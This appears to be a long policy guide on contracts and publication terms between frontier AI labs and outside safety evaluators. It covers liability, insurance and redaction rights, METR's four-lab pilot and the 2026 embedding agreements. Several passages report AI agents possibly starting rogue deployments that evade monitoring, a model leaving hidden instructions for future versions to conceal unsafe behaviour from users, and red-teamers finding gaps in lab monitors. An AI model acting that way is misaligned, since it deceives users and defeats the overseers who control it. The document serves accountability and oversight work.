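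Supplier contracts often cap each side's liability at the fees paid in the last twelve months. If the evaluator is unpaid, that cap is zero. The evaluator then owes nothing if its late report costs the lab $200,000, and the lab owes nothing if it wrongly cuts off access and wastes $200,000 of the evaluator's staff time.

The exceptions to the liability cap are more dangerous. Anthropic's form caps liability at the total paid and payable under the agreement, which is also zero for unpaid work. The cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality or to the contractor's indemnity, a promise to cover Anthropic's losses when outsiders bring certain claims. Anthropic gives no indemnity in return.

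Suppose an evaluator with a $3 million annual budget negligently leaves a test network open. An agent gets out and damages the systems of another company, which sues the lab. A court awards $4 million, and the lab spends $800,000 on lawyers. Under an uncapped indemnity, the evaluator could owe $4.8 million, or 160% of its budget.

The evaluator could ask to cap its liability at $1 million for everything, including confidentiality and the indemnity, except fraud and deliberate wrongdoing. Alternatively, each side could pay in proportion to its fault. If the lab had approved the network settings and a court found the evaluator 25% responsible, the evaluator would owe $1.2 million of the $4.8 million. The figures in the last column are based on an insurance policy that covers the claim up to $1 million, after the evaluator pays the first $50,000.

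| Wording | Evaluator owes | Evaluator pays after insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped indemnity | $4.8 million | $3.8 million |
| Fixed cap of $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Payment by share of fault, here 25% | $1.2 million | $200,000 |

A fixed cap on the evaluator's liability is more predictable and easier to insure. Dividing liability by fault is fairer when both sides control the test, but they may spend months arguing about percentages. The two sides can also combine these approaches, so that the evaluator pays its share up to the cap.

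A lab may object that a leak of its model's weights would cost far more than $1 million, but a small nonprofit could not pay that much whatever the contract said. The cap limits only money, so the lab could still ask a court to stop a disclosure. Without a cap, the lab would mainly gain a threat to use against the evaluator in a dispute over a critical report.

Two smaller terms in Anthropic's form affect the same risk. The contractor guarantees that it has no "actual or potential conflicts of interest", a promise METR could hardly make after disclosing its staff's social ties to lab employees. Anthropic can end the contract immediately after a breach. An evaluator should promise only that it has disclosed the conflicts it knows of, and attach a list. The indemnity also excludes claims that arise from following Anthropic's written instructions, so an evaluator should get any instructions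 about a test environment in writing.

### Insurance

Anthropic's form requires at least $1 million each of general liability, employer's liability and umbrella cover, which adds to the other policies. It does not list cyber or professional liability insurance, although a project's statement of work can add them. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage, and they commonly exclude data breaches and professional mistakes. An evaluator could therefore buy everything on the list and still have no cover for a data leak.

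METR (2026) described two incidents that show what cyber insurance might need to cover. In March 2026 attackers stole METR's access key for public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May METR saw attackers probe its public systems and try, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case. Both incidents would still have taken up staff time. A contract should also settle who bears the loss if attackers spend credits that a lab donated.

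Before signing, an evaluator should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers damage caused by an AI agent during a test. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add a standard generative AI exclusion to general liability policies. The evaluator should also ask about liability it takes on by contract, because many policies exclude liability that exists only because the policyholder agreed to it. An indemnity can therefore be uninsured even if the evaluator has an insurance certificate.

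### Ending the agreement

Anthropic can end its standard contract at any time without giving a reason, but the contractor can't. If Anthropic does so, the contractor must stop at once, deliver its unfinished work, and return and destroy the material it created under the agreement. A lab with these rights could end an assessment the day before publication and collect the draft.

A lab needs to be able to cut off access immediately if it suspects a leak, but it has much less need to end the whole project without notice. If the lab ends the project early, the evaluator should keep its right to publish what it has found and to disclose that the work ended early.

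If the evaluator destroys its evidence, it protects the lab's secrets but cannot answer a challenge to its report. The lab could keep a sealed copy of the transcripts and settings for three years and open it if either side disputes a finding. If the lab might have a motive to lose the copy, it would be better for an outside custodian to hold it. The evaluator should also ask for time to delete its backups, since few systems can erase backups on the day a contract ends.

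Disputes under Anthropic's form go to courts in San Francisco. A lawsuit could take years, but a disagreement over a report needs an answer in days. The agreement could give two named executives five working days to settle it, then a neutral expert another ten. The parties should choose the expert when they sign, because they may disagree about whom to pick once a dispute has started.

### Talking to regulators

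Both labs' texts allow disclosures that the law compels, provided the disclosing party tries to let the lab contest or limit them. This exception does not cover a researcher who voluntarily reports a danger, so the researcher may be in breach.

US law overrides the contract in some cases. Nobody may use a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible breach of securities law. Federal trade secrets law also protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has protected certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't clearly cover an outside evaluator's staff.

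These protections leave a gap when a model is dangerous but no one has broken the law. The contract should let an evaluator report a serious danger or suspected lawbreaking to a relevant government body without telling the lab first. A lab is more likely to accept this if the exception covers only reports to authorities and the ordinary publication rules still apply to statements to journalists.

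### Insider trading

Some legal duties apply whatever the contract says. In the US, a person who agrees to keep information confidential and then trades on it can be liable for insider trading if a reasonable investor would consider the information important. Poor evaluation results for an unreleased model could easily qualify. The ban covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones, but evaluators will encounter it more often if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

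A ban on owning shares only in the lab under review is too narrow. In 2024 a jury found a drug company executive liable for trading in a competitor's securities after he learned in confidence that his employer was about to be sold. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who learns of a long delay at OpenAI and buys shares in Google's parent company could be liable. Someone who made $10,000 this way could have to repay it with interest and face a civil penalty of up to $30,000, apart from any criminal charge. US rules against derivatives fraud can also apply to bets on prediction markets, and METR's confidentiality policy already warns staff about such bets.

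The simplest policy is to bar everyone at the organisation from trading individual shares in any frontier lab, its parent or its main suppliers, while allowing broad index funds. The policy should also forbid showing unpublished reports to donors that hold a lab's shares, since they could learn something that would make their next trade illegal.

A lab's stock market listing may also affect when an evaluator can publish. US law restricts what a company can say to investors around a share offering, and the lab's lawyers may worry that an evaluator's report will look like the lab's own statement if the lab helped edit it. The evaluator should agree with the lab beforehand that a listing will not postpone publication.

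### Export controls and staff nationality

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, even if the material never leaves the United States. US permanent residents and people with asylum or refugee status are exempt. For other foreign nationals, whether a licence is needed depends on the material and the person's country.

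The contract should require the lab to classify controlled material before sharing it, because the lab knows its own technology best. The evaluator then decides who can open the material. Biology and cybersecurity teams need to be particularly careful, because some technical information about dangerous pathogens and hacking tools has long been controlled.

The rules on model weights are less settled. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule containing these controls and not enforce it in the meantime. An evaluator that will hold weights should get legal advice shortly before it receives them.

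Hiring only US citizens to comply with export rules is legally risky. US law generally prohibits employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship against permanent residents, refugees and others it protects, and the Justice Department has penalised companies that used export rules to justify such discrimination.

### Personal data

Transcripts of a model at work often contain names, email addresses and private conversations. Anthropic bars METR's embedded team from customer data, according to a Reuters story on NDTV, and this restriction removes the largest source of such personal information. But interview notes and records of a lab's own use of its models can still identify its employees.

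European and British data protection law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. Anthropic's standard privacy terms require a contractor to use protected information only on Anthropic's behalf. But an evaluator that chooses its own questions is probably a controller, even if the contract calls it a processor, so it has its own duties to the people in the data. Asking the lab to remove names before it shares the files is usually easier for both sides.

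Anthropic's terms also require a contractor to give notice of a security incident within 48 hours of discovering it, even if the contractor does not yet know how serious it is. An evaluator that accepts this deadline needs someone who can send the notice on a weekend.

### Handling rivals' secrets

US, British and EU competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and exchanges of sensitive information between them can be illegal even if they go through an intermediary. For example, an evaluator might tell OpenAI that Anthropic has postponed a model by two months, and OpenAI might then delay its own launch. Even if the evaluator only meant to reduce the pressure to rush, it would have passed a competitor's plans to a rival and breached Anthropic's confidence.

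The separate private reports from METR's pilot are a safer model, as long as each lab's report contains only that lab's information and public information. An evaluator should also keep separate project teams where it can, and avoid passing proposals about prices, launch dates or slowdowns between labs. If several labs want to discuss these topics together, they need their own competition lawyers present.

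### Safe harbours for groups without a contract

Students, journalists and small research groups often test public models with an ordinary account, which requires no negotiation but leaves them without negotiated protection. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecoms and internet policy, says researchers risk claims for copyright infringement, breach of contract and getting around terms of service. A lab can also close the account. Even a lab that welcomes research may ban a researcher by mistake, because probing a model for dangerous answers looks much like misuse.

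*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that labs make two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a lab not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a lab might protect only researchers it likes, the paper suggests letting universities or another independent body approve researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

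The proposal drew on a review of seven large AI companies' policies, access and enforcement. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes the review and reports that many speakers at an October 2024 workshop supported the idea. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out there that existing legal protections cover software security testing. He wanted the law to explicitly cover research into bias, toxic content and other harmful outputs.

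Labs have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after seeing an early draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also pay outsiders who report certain flaws in their AI systems. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. But the labs' programmes protect only the testing their rules describe, and researchers still have less protection against losing their accounts than against lawsuits.

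A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. If a researcher's agent breaks into another company's server, the lab's promise is no defence against that company or a prosecutor. A group without a contract should save a dated copy of the safe harbour's rules, stay within them and keep a log of its tests. These records would also help if the group later applied for deeper access.

### Checklist before the first call

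Some of these papers are only for the evaluator's own use, so that nobody has to invent a position during a call with the lab. A small group can keep most of the papers to a page each, and should spend its legal budget on the draft agreement.

| Paper | What it settles | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| Written authority to sign | Who can bind the organisation or its fiscal sponsor | Board or sponsor |
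| Short two-way confidentiality agreement | What the parties can discuss before the main contract | Lawyer |
| Draft access agreement, with a blank schedule | The evaluator's preferred wording for every clause, including publication | Lawyer and director |
| List of terms to refuse | When the negotiator must stop and ask the board | Board |
| Conflict disclosures | Which ties the lab and readers should know about, and who must stay out | Designated conflicts officer |
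| Security summary | What protection exists now, and any certificate still to come | Security lead |
| Insurance certificates and the insurer's written answers | Which losses have cover, and up to what amount | Insurance broker |
| Trading policy signed by all staff | Which shares and bets are off limits | Lawyer |
| Export and data plan | Who may open controlled material, and how to handle personal data | Lawyer and security lead |
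| Rules for separating labs' information | Who works on which lab, and what they can share | Director |
| Procedure for reporting danger or wrongdoing | Which authority to contact, and who can advise staff in confidence | Lawyer and board |

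## Who decides what is published

The publication clause in an evaluator's draft agreement affects what the public learns more than any other clause. It can prevent even an evaluator with deep access and secure funding from telling anyone what it found.

An approval right is a lab's contractual power to stop an evaluator from publishing. A redaction right is weaker, because the lab can have information removed from a report but can't stop the report from appearing. If the lab has only a right to notice, it sees the draft and can comment, and the evaluator decides what to change. The table lists terms from least to most favourable to the evaluator.

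| Terms | What the lab can do | What a reader can infer from a published report | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | Keep everything private | There is no report, and its absence means nothing | METR's confidential tests in 2023 |
| Approval right | Block the report or bargain over its wording | The lab was willing to accept this version | SecureBio's work for Anthropic |
| Redaction right over any non-public information | Remove any fact that isn't already public | The evaluator chose the conclusions, but the remaining evidence may be one-sided | METR's pilot with four labs |
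| Redaction right over listed categories | Remove only trade secrets, for example, or details that would help an attacker | Most of the missing evidence is probably sensitive | METR's embedded work at Anthropic |
| Notice only | Point out errors and ask for changes | The evaluator is responsible for everything in the report and everything left out | METR's own analysis in the pilot |

An approval right affects a report even if the lab never uses it, because the evaluator knows while writing that the lab could. It also makes the absence of a report hard to interpret, since the lab may have blocked a bad result, the work may be unfinished, or there may have been no evaluation.

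A lab's right to redact any non-public information can amount to almost a veto over publication. If an evaluator learns through confidential access that a lab's monitoring system missed 30 of 100 simulated attacks, that result is non-public, and the lab could remove it from the report. An evaluator that accepts such a broad right should add a term to the agreement that bars the lab from redacting the conclusions.

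Listing the categories of information a lab may redact works only if the categories are narrow. "Commercially sensitive information" would cover nearly any bad result, since bad results can drive away a lab's customers. Banning certain reasons for redaction also helps. Under Apollo Research's pilot terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

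### METR's pilot with four labs

The *Frontier Risk Report* shows how these terms work in practice. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out the original plan to assess each company periodically as a whole and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May.

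METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that labs use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The labs also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how each lab used and monitored AI internally, and how fast the technology was progressing.

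METR first wrote a private report for each lab. Each lab then approved the non-public facts about itself that METR could disclose, and could have METR remove or anonymise others. METR wrote the public report, which no lab had the right to approve. METR sent the labs a courtesy draft a week before publication, then made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

Until a lab approved the release of any of its non-public information, it could also make a silent exit, leaving without METR disclosing that it had left. A lab could apparently read its private report before deciding whether to stay. If it left, it couldn't stop METR from reporting on the other three, but it could keep its own results out. The silent exit therefore gave each lab part of the power of an approval right.

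METR concluded that the labs' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR's own *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date. METR's terms with the labs were better than before, since under some earlier arrangements it had to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval.

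### What METR left out

METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It wanted to stay on good terms with labs, and this affected its decisions, including the design of the pilot, as it did in the later Hugging Face investigation. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the labs' capabilities or safety.

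Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. But METR may have demanded stronger proof for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. If so, the report would give too favourable an impression even though every sentence in it was true. Readers can't check this because they can't see the claims METR dropped.

A better defence of avoiding comparisons is that a ranking could have made Anthropic look worse than its rivals because Anthropic had let METR examine it more closely. The report drew on a separate exercise, initiated by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But if readers can't tell which lab has unusually poor safeguards, that lab faces less pressure to improve them.

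A commenter on METR's summary of the report objected that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Gyges similarly argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. If a lab stops cooperating, METR loses access to unreleased models, while the lab loses only an outside opinion that hardly anyone required it to have in early 2026.

METR says in the report that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these pressures. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks METR published something false, but it doesn't fully address concerns about what METR omitted, which only someone who had seen the private reports could settle.

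METR has shown in other work that it will criticise a lab in public. Eleven days before the pilot report appeared, METR published its view that the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought a staff survey that Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it. Five months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so the criticism evidently didn't end the relationship. This is only one case, though, and a lab may more easily forgive criticism of its reasoning than a finding that its models are dangerous.

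The imbalance has probably also shrunk since the pilot. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, and METR's withdrawal would now embarrass either company. An evaluator can use that leverage to ask for better publication terms, but may lose it if public attention moves on.

### When labs leave silently

A silent exit can mislead readers even if the evaluator is honest about the labs that remain. Suppose an evaluator assesses ten labs and finds serious safety problems at four. Three of those four read their private reports and leave, and the evaluator publishes accurate results for the other seven.

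| | Labs | Labs with serious problems | Share with serious problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labs assessed | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Labs in the published report | 7 | 1 | 14% |

A reader would conclude that about one lab in seven has a serious problem, when the true figure is two in five. Assessing the remaining labs more carefully wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from the labs that are missing.

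Disclosing that the evaluator had invited ten labs would help a lot. The reader would know that three were missing and that anywhere from none to all of them might have serious problems, so the share of all ten with serious problems must be between 10% and 40%. This range is wide, but the reader would no longer mistake 14% for the share among all ten.

Some labs leave for innocent reasons, such as having too few staff to answer questions. If one of the six sound labs also left, the report would cover six labs, one of them with a serious problem. A reader who knew that the evaluator had invited ten labs could conclude only that between 10% and 50% of them had a serious problem. The evaluator could narrow this range by reporting separately how many labs declined at the start and how many left after seeing their private reports. A lab that declined at the start hadn't seen the evaluator's findings,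 so its absence is weaker evidence of a bad result.

METR's executive summary names the four labs that took part but doesn't give the number invited. If METR invited only those four, none left and there is no selection problem. If others did leave, the published results probably look better than the full set would, because labs with bad results have the most reason to leave. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain METR's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. Its more reassuring finding, that agents couldn't make these deployments highly robust, would be less certain if a lab with weak monitoring had left.

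There are so few frontier labs that disclosing how many were invited to an assessment comes close to naming those that did not take part. If METR had reported that it invited five labs and four took part, people would have tried to guess the fifth. They might have guessed Amazon or xAI, since both have given METR access to models in the past. There is no evidence that either was invited to the pilot or left it, and such guesses could harm a lab that had done nothing wrong. A lab that expected this might refuse even to discuss an assessment, and the public would have learned less from a pilot with two labs than from one with four.

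One compromise would let a lab withdraw without public disclosure only until it receives its private report. Before then, the lab has a fair claim to protection because it is trying an unfamiliar process and doesn't know what the evaluator will find. If it withdrew later, the evaluator would disclose the withdrawal without giving a reason. Announcing each engagement at the start would be simpler still. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced their evaluators in the autumn of 2026, so people will notice if a promised report never appears.

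### Redaction statements

Redactions can cause a similar problem within a single report. If an evaluator has ten findings and the lab removes the three worst, the other seven can mislead readers even if they are all accurate. The evaluator can use a redaction summary statement to tell readers whether the missing material matters. In the pilot, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. If important information had been redacted, METR would have had to "qualify" the statement, as an accountant qualifies an opinion on a company's accounts.

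The test is subjective, as METR admitted. Labs removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not think them important enough to mention individually. A reader who trusts METR's conclusions can probably accept this, but someone who wants to check them independently would want to know about every supporting detail.

METR's October 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic needed a much stronger warning. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR told readers that some of the key findings behind its conclusions about risk "were redacted". He says Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might keep AI from speeding up research even further, and that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion on perhaps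 the most important question in the report, but can't examine the analysis behind it. METR's disclosure of the redactions still helps them, because they know which conclusion to treat with caution.

An evaluator also needs to state what it had a chance to judge. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report so that METR could compare them. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR said that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. The February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A reader who saw only that METR had disputed no redactions might wrongly assume that it had approved the omissions.

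### Disputing a redaction in public

If the evaluator and the lab disagree about a redaction, the evaluator can say so publicly without revealing the information. Suppose a lab's monitoring failed for 11 days, and the lab requires the evaluator to remove that number on security grounds. The evaluator could write that the lab removed the length of a past monitoring failure, that the lab has since fixed the fault, and that the evaluator doesn't think the number would help an attacker. Readers would then know about the failure and the disagreement over the redaction, though not how long the failure lasted, and journalists could ask the lab to justify the redaction.

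METR has a right of this kind in its October agreement with Anthropic, and Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. The lab may still object to the wording, because an explanation can reveal part of the withheld information. If the evaluator wrote that the missing number would make readers more worried, readers could infer that the failure was long. The contract could specify what a public objection may include, such as the type of information, the lab's stated reason and whether the evaluator accepts that reason.

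The right has little effect if the evaluator is reluctant to use it. METR set a high bar for contesting redactions in the pilot, which suggests it would let many doubtful ones pass. If the contract required a list of every redaction, with its category and approximate length, publishing it would be a routine step rather than an accusation, so it would not depend on the evaluator's willingness to confront the lab.

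A list of redactions can't cover information the evaluator never received. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property. Withholding a document keeps its contents out of the report as effectively as redacting them would. The evaluator should therefore also publish a list of the information it requested but didn't receive.

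### Why labs want control

Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about leaking trade secrets. A source in a later Reuters story on NDTV saw a more basic difficulty: the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and important evidence about risk. METR's study of research at Anthropic shows this problem. To explain why AI is speeding up the work, an evaluator may need to describe which tasks the company has automated and what still slows it down, information that matters greatly to both the public and Anthropic's competitors.

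Publishing some details would also help people misuse a model or attack a lab. In October 2026 METR's *Updates* announced that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. The public should know that the system had weaknesses, but step-by-step instructions for exploiting them could help attackers, at least until OpenAI has fixed them. Future models might also learn to evade monitoring if a detailed report ended up in their training data.

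METR accepts part of this argument. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), it wrote that labs need not share everything about their models and that transparency sometimes trades off against security. It wanted labs to disclose how they decide whether to scale up a model and how they reduce the risks of internal use. It also wanted much stronger protection for whistleblowers, so that the public could be confident the labs were following their own policies.

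These concerns justify a right to redact, but not a right to approve. A lab can protect a trade secret by removing it, without blocking the whole report. It also doesn't need an approval right to get mistakes corrected. In the pilot, METR gave the labs only notice and still made corrections.

A better argument for giving the lab broad control is that nobody can list every sensitive fact in advance. A competitor may uncover a secret by combining two details that are harmless separately, and the evaluator may not know enough about the business to notice. A contract could let the lab request a redaction that isn't on the agreed list and have a neutral expert decide within a few days, while the evaluator keeps control of everything else.

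### What METR asks of labs

METR has become more specific over time about how it should work with labs. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that its early work was informal and calls for evaluators to have formal arrangements and commitments on access. After the pilot, METR added that future assessments need clearer standards for what the lab should disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR also says its report on Anthropic will openly describe the scope, access and limitations of the work.

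In October 2026 METR published proposals for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of AI. One was for developers to allow private interviews with staff, who may otherwise keep quiet about safety concerns. But these interviews are of limited use if the lab controls what the evaluator can do with the information. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from staff conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

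METR also asked for timely publication, because a lab that cannot block a report may still be able to delay it. If a contract gives the lab 15 working days to request redactions from each new draft, four rounds of review could take about 12 weeks, even if the evaluator revised each draft overnight. By then the lab might have replaced the model. The contract can prevent this by allowing only one full review and a shorter second review of the changes, and by treating a missed deadline as consent.

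Even without such a dispute, METR published its pilot report 64 days after the assessment period ended. METR warned in the report that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust in the coming months, so its more reassuring finding was already becoming outdated when readers first saw it. An evaluator that finds an urgent danger should be able to publish a short warning first and the full evidence later.

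METR's third proposal was openness about redactions and limits on access. This is the easiest of the three for a lab to accept because it reveals no secrets, and it helps readers even when the lab refuses everything else. But it would also make a lab's refusals visible to its rivals, customers and the government, which may be the main reason for a lab to resist it.

METR proposed broader access in a separate plan for assessing whether a company's models are aligned. It wrote that independent researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. In November OpenAI acknowledged, in a footnote that Mother Jones quotes, that its planned assessment with METR would be "less expansive" than this proposal. METR's proposals bind a lab only if it signs a contract that includes them.

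### The planned second round

In May METR tentatively planned to run a similar assessment of several labs in late 2026. METR's *Featured Research* listed only the February to March edition on 23 October, and its home page did not feature a second one in mid-November. Its updates page, checked for announcements up to 5 November, doesn't mention a second edition, but it also omits the first, so this is weak evidence that no second edition had been published.

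A second round may nevertheless be under way. METR published nothing from the first round until three months after work began, so an assessment that started in October might not appear until early 2027. METR has not announced which labs would take part or on what terms.

METR's published autumn work has been with individual companies. It reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it tested OpenAI's monitoring. This work gives more detail about each company than the pilot did, but it doesn't cover Google or Meta, which were both in the pilot. If METR repeats the industry-wide assessment, it could ask every lab for the narrower redaction right that Anthropic has accepted. A lab that has not publicly promised to admit evaluators may still insist on being able to withdraw without public disclosure, and METR would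 have to decide whether including that lab is worth the concession.

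## The 2026 agreements to place evaluators inside labs

An embedded evaluator can look for evidence inside a lab instead of waiting for the lab to send it. The closest precedent is the resident bank examiner. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, keeps examiners at the largest ones all year. They read internal reports and question staff, so they can notice problems as they develop.

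The law requires a bank to open its books to examiners and makes obstructing an examination a crime, whereas a lab admits AI evaluators by contract and can end the arrangement. Bank examiners report to a regulator and keep most of their findings confidential, while an embedded evaluator usually intends to publish and depends on readers to press the lab to fix the problems it finds.

### Why evaluators want to be inside

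Labs used to bring in outsiders mostly near the end of development. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, for example, describes how outsiders tested GPT-5 for abilities such as scheming, planning laboratory work and attacking computer systems. These tests can show what a nearly finished model does, but not what happened during its training or how the lab was already using it.

Training records can also show why a model did well on a test. A model might accept being shut down in a test because it generally accepts human control, or because the lab trained it to pass that kind of test. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation, who argued that outsiders need training data and test logs to tell which is true.

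Some bad behaviour may also be visible only during training. According to the UA.News article *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator that received only the finished model might never have seen these instructions.

Apollo Research argues that testing a final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That seems right, but it doesn't prove many researchers' belief that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own safety staff did not prevent it. An outsider would have had to watch the right test at the right time or find the weakness beforehand. Finding the weakness beforehand is more realistic, since METR and Redwood Research did find weaknesses in OpenAI's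 monitoring that summer.

### The September pledges and the talks that followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let in independent evaluators and give them access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for evaluators to be able to publish without editorial control, and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

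OpenAI set out principles for outside assessments that month. According to Reuters' summary, the lab and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should control their findings, while labs may protect sensitive information. The last two principles conflict whenever the sensitive information is the finding or the only good evidence for it.

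Despite their pledges, both labs were still seeking strict editorial control in private talks as of 5 October, two people told Reuters. The talks also covered a proposal to have lab employees observe the evaluators as they worked, to prevent leaks. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one of these people.

Anthropic replied that the claim about control did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved a right to comment on and approve reports while they learned how its models worked and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose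 whether it had made major redactions.

These accounts come from unnamed people and from two companies defending themselves, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic changed its position or why. Its announcement a few days later did match what it had told Reuters. It gave METR broad publication rights and included an approval right over newer partners.

### Anthropic's three tiers

NDTV reported that METR's six embedded employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is a more useful standard than "employee-like" access, since most employees of a large company can't open most of its files. The METR employees can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

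Each exclusion protects a legitimate interest but also limits what METR can check. Without customer data, METR can't directly check how often Claude misbehaves with the public. Legal privilege normally keeps communications with lawyers confidential, so companies often have lawyers lead data breach investigations to protect the results. If Anthropic did this after an AI incident, METR might not see the most thorough account of what went wrong.

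The exclusion of architecture may matter more as models change. Monitoring currently depends heavily on models reasoning in readable text, and some safety researchers fear that future designs will do more of this reasoning in internal signals that people can't read. METR could presumably still test how much the written reasoning reveals, but it would have to rely on Anthropic's description of how the design works.

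METR is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-like access and have publication rights similar to those in the second tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions.

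SecureBio is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after this review.

A trial period is reasonable for an evaluator that has never handled a lab's secrets. But a first-tier evaluator needs the lab's approval for its report and wants the lab to promote it to a higher tier, so it has two reasons to soften its criticism. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by setting the conditions for promotion in advance and basing them on security and competence. For example, an evaluator that completed two reviews without a leak could move up automatically, whatever the reviews concluded.

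The first tier also falls short of Amodei's call for publication without editorial control. Anthropic could answer that he was talking about embedded evaluators and that SecureBio isn't one yet. That answer would be fair as long as Anthropic doesn't count first-tier reviews towards its pledge.

### OpenAI's summer trial

OpenAI tried embedding evaluators before either chief executive made a pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood tested its monitoring system, and OpenAI gave one researcher from each organisation access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

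OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. These terms don't fit well with the standard practice that OpenAI described to Reuters in October, though OpenAI may have changed its practice since then. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

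OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An embedding agreement could allow for verification by including a return visit of a day or two for the same researchers to retry the same attacks.

### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI described its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as a first phase that would focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or internal use. In its announcement, quoted by ITPro, OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

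Apollo's agreement is the most detailed of the four. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on later versions. If all six work full time, that is about 500 working days in total. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face incident had a combined 18 working days at OpenAI.

The team will test four claims that OpenAI would need to establish to show that a model isn't working against it.

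1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
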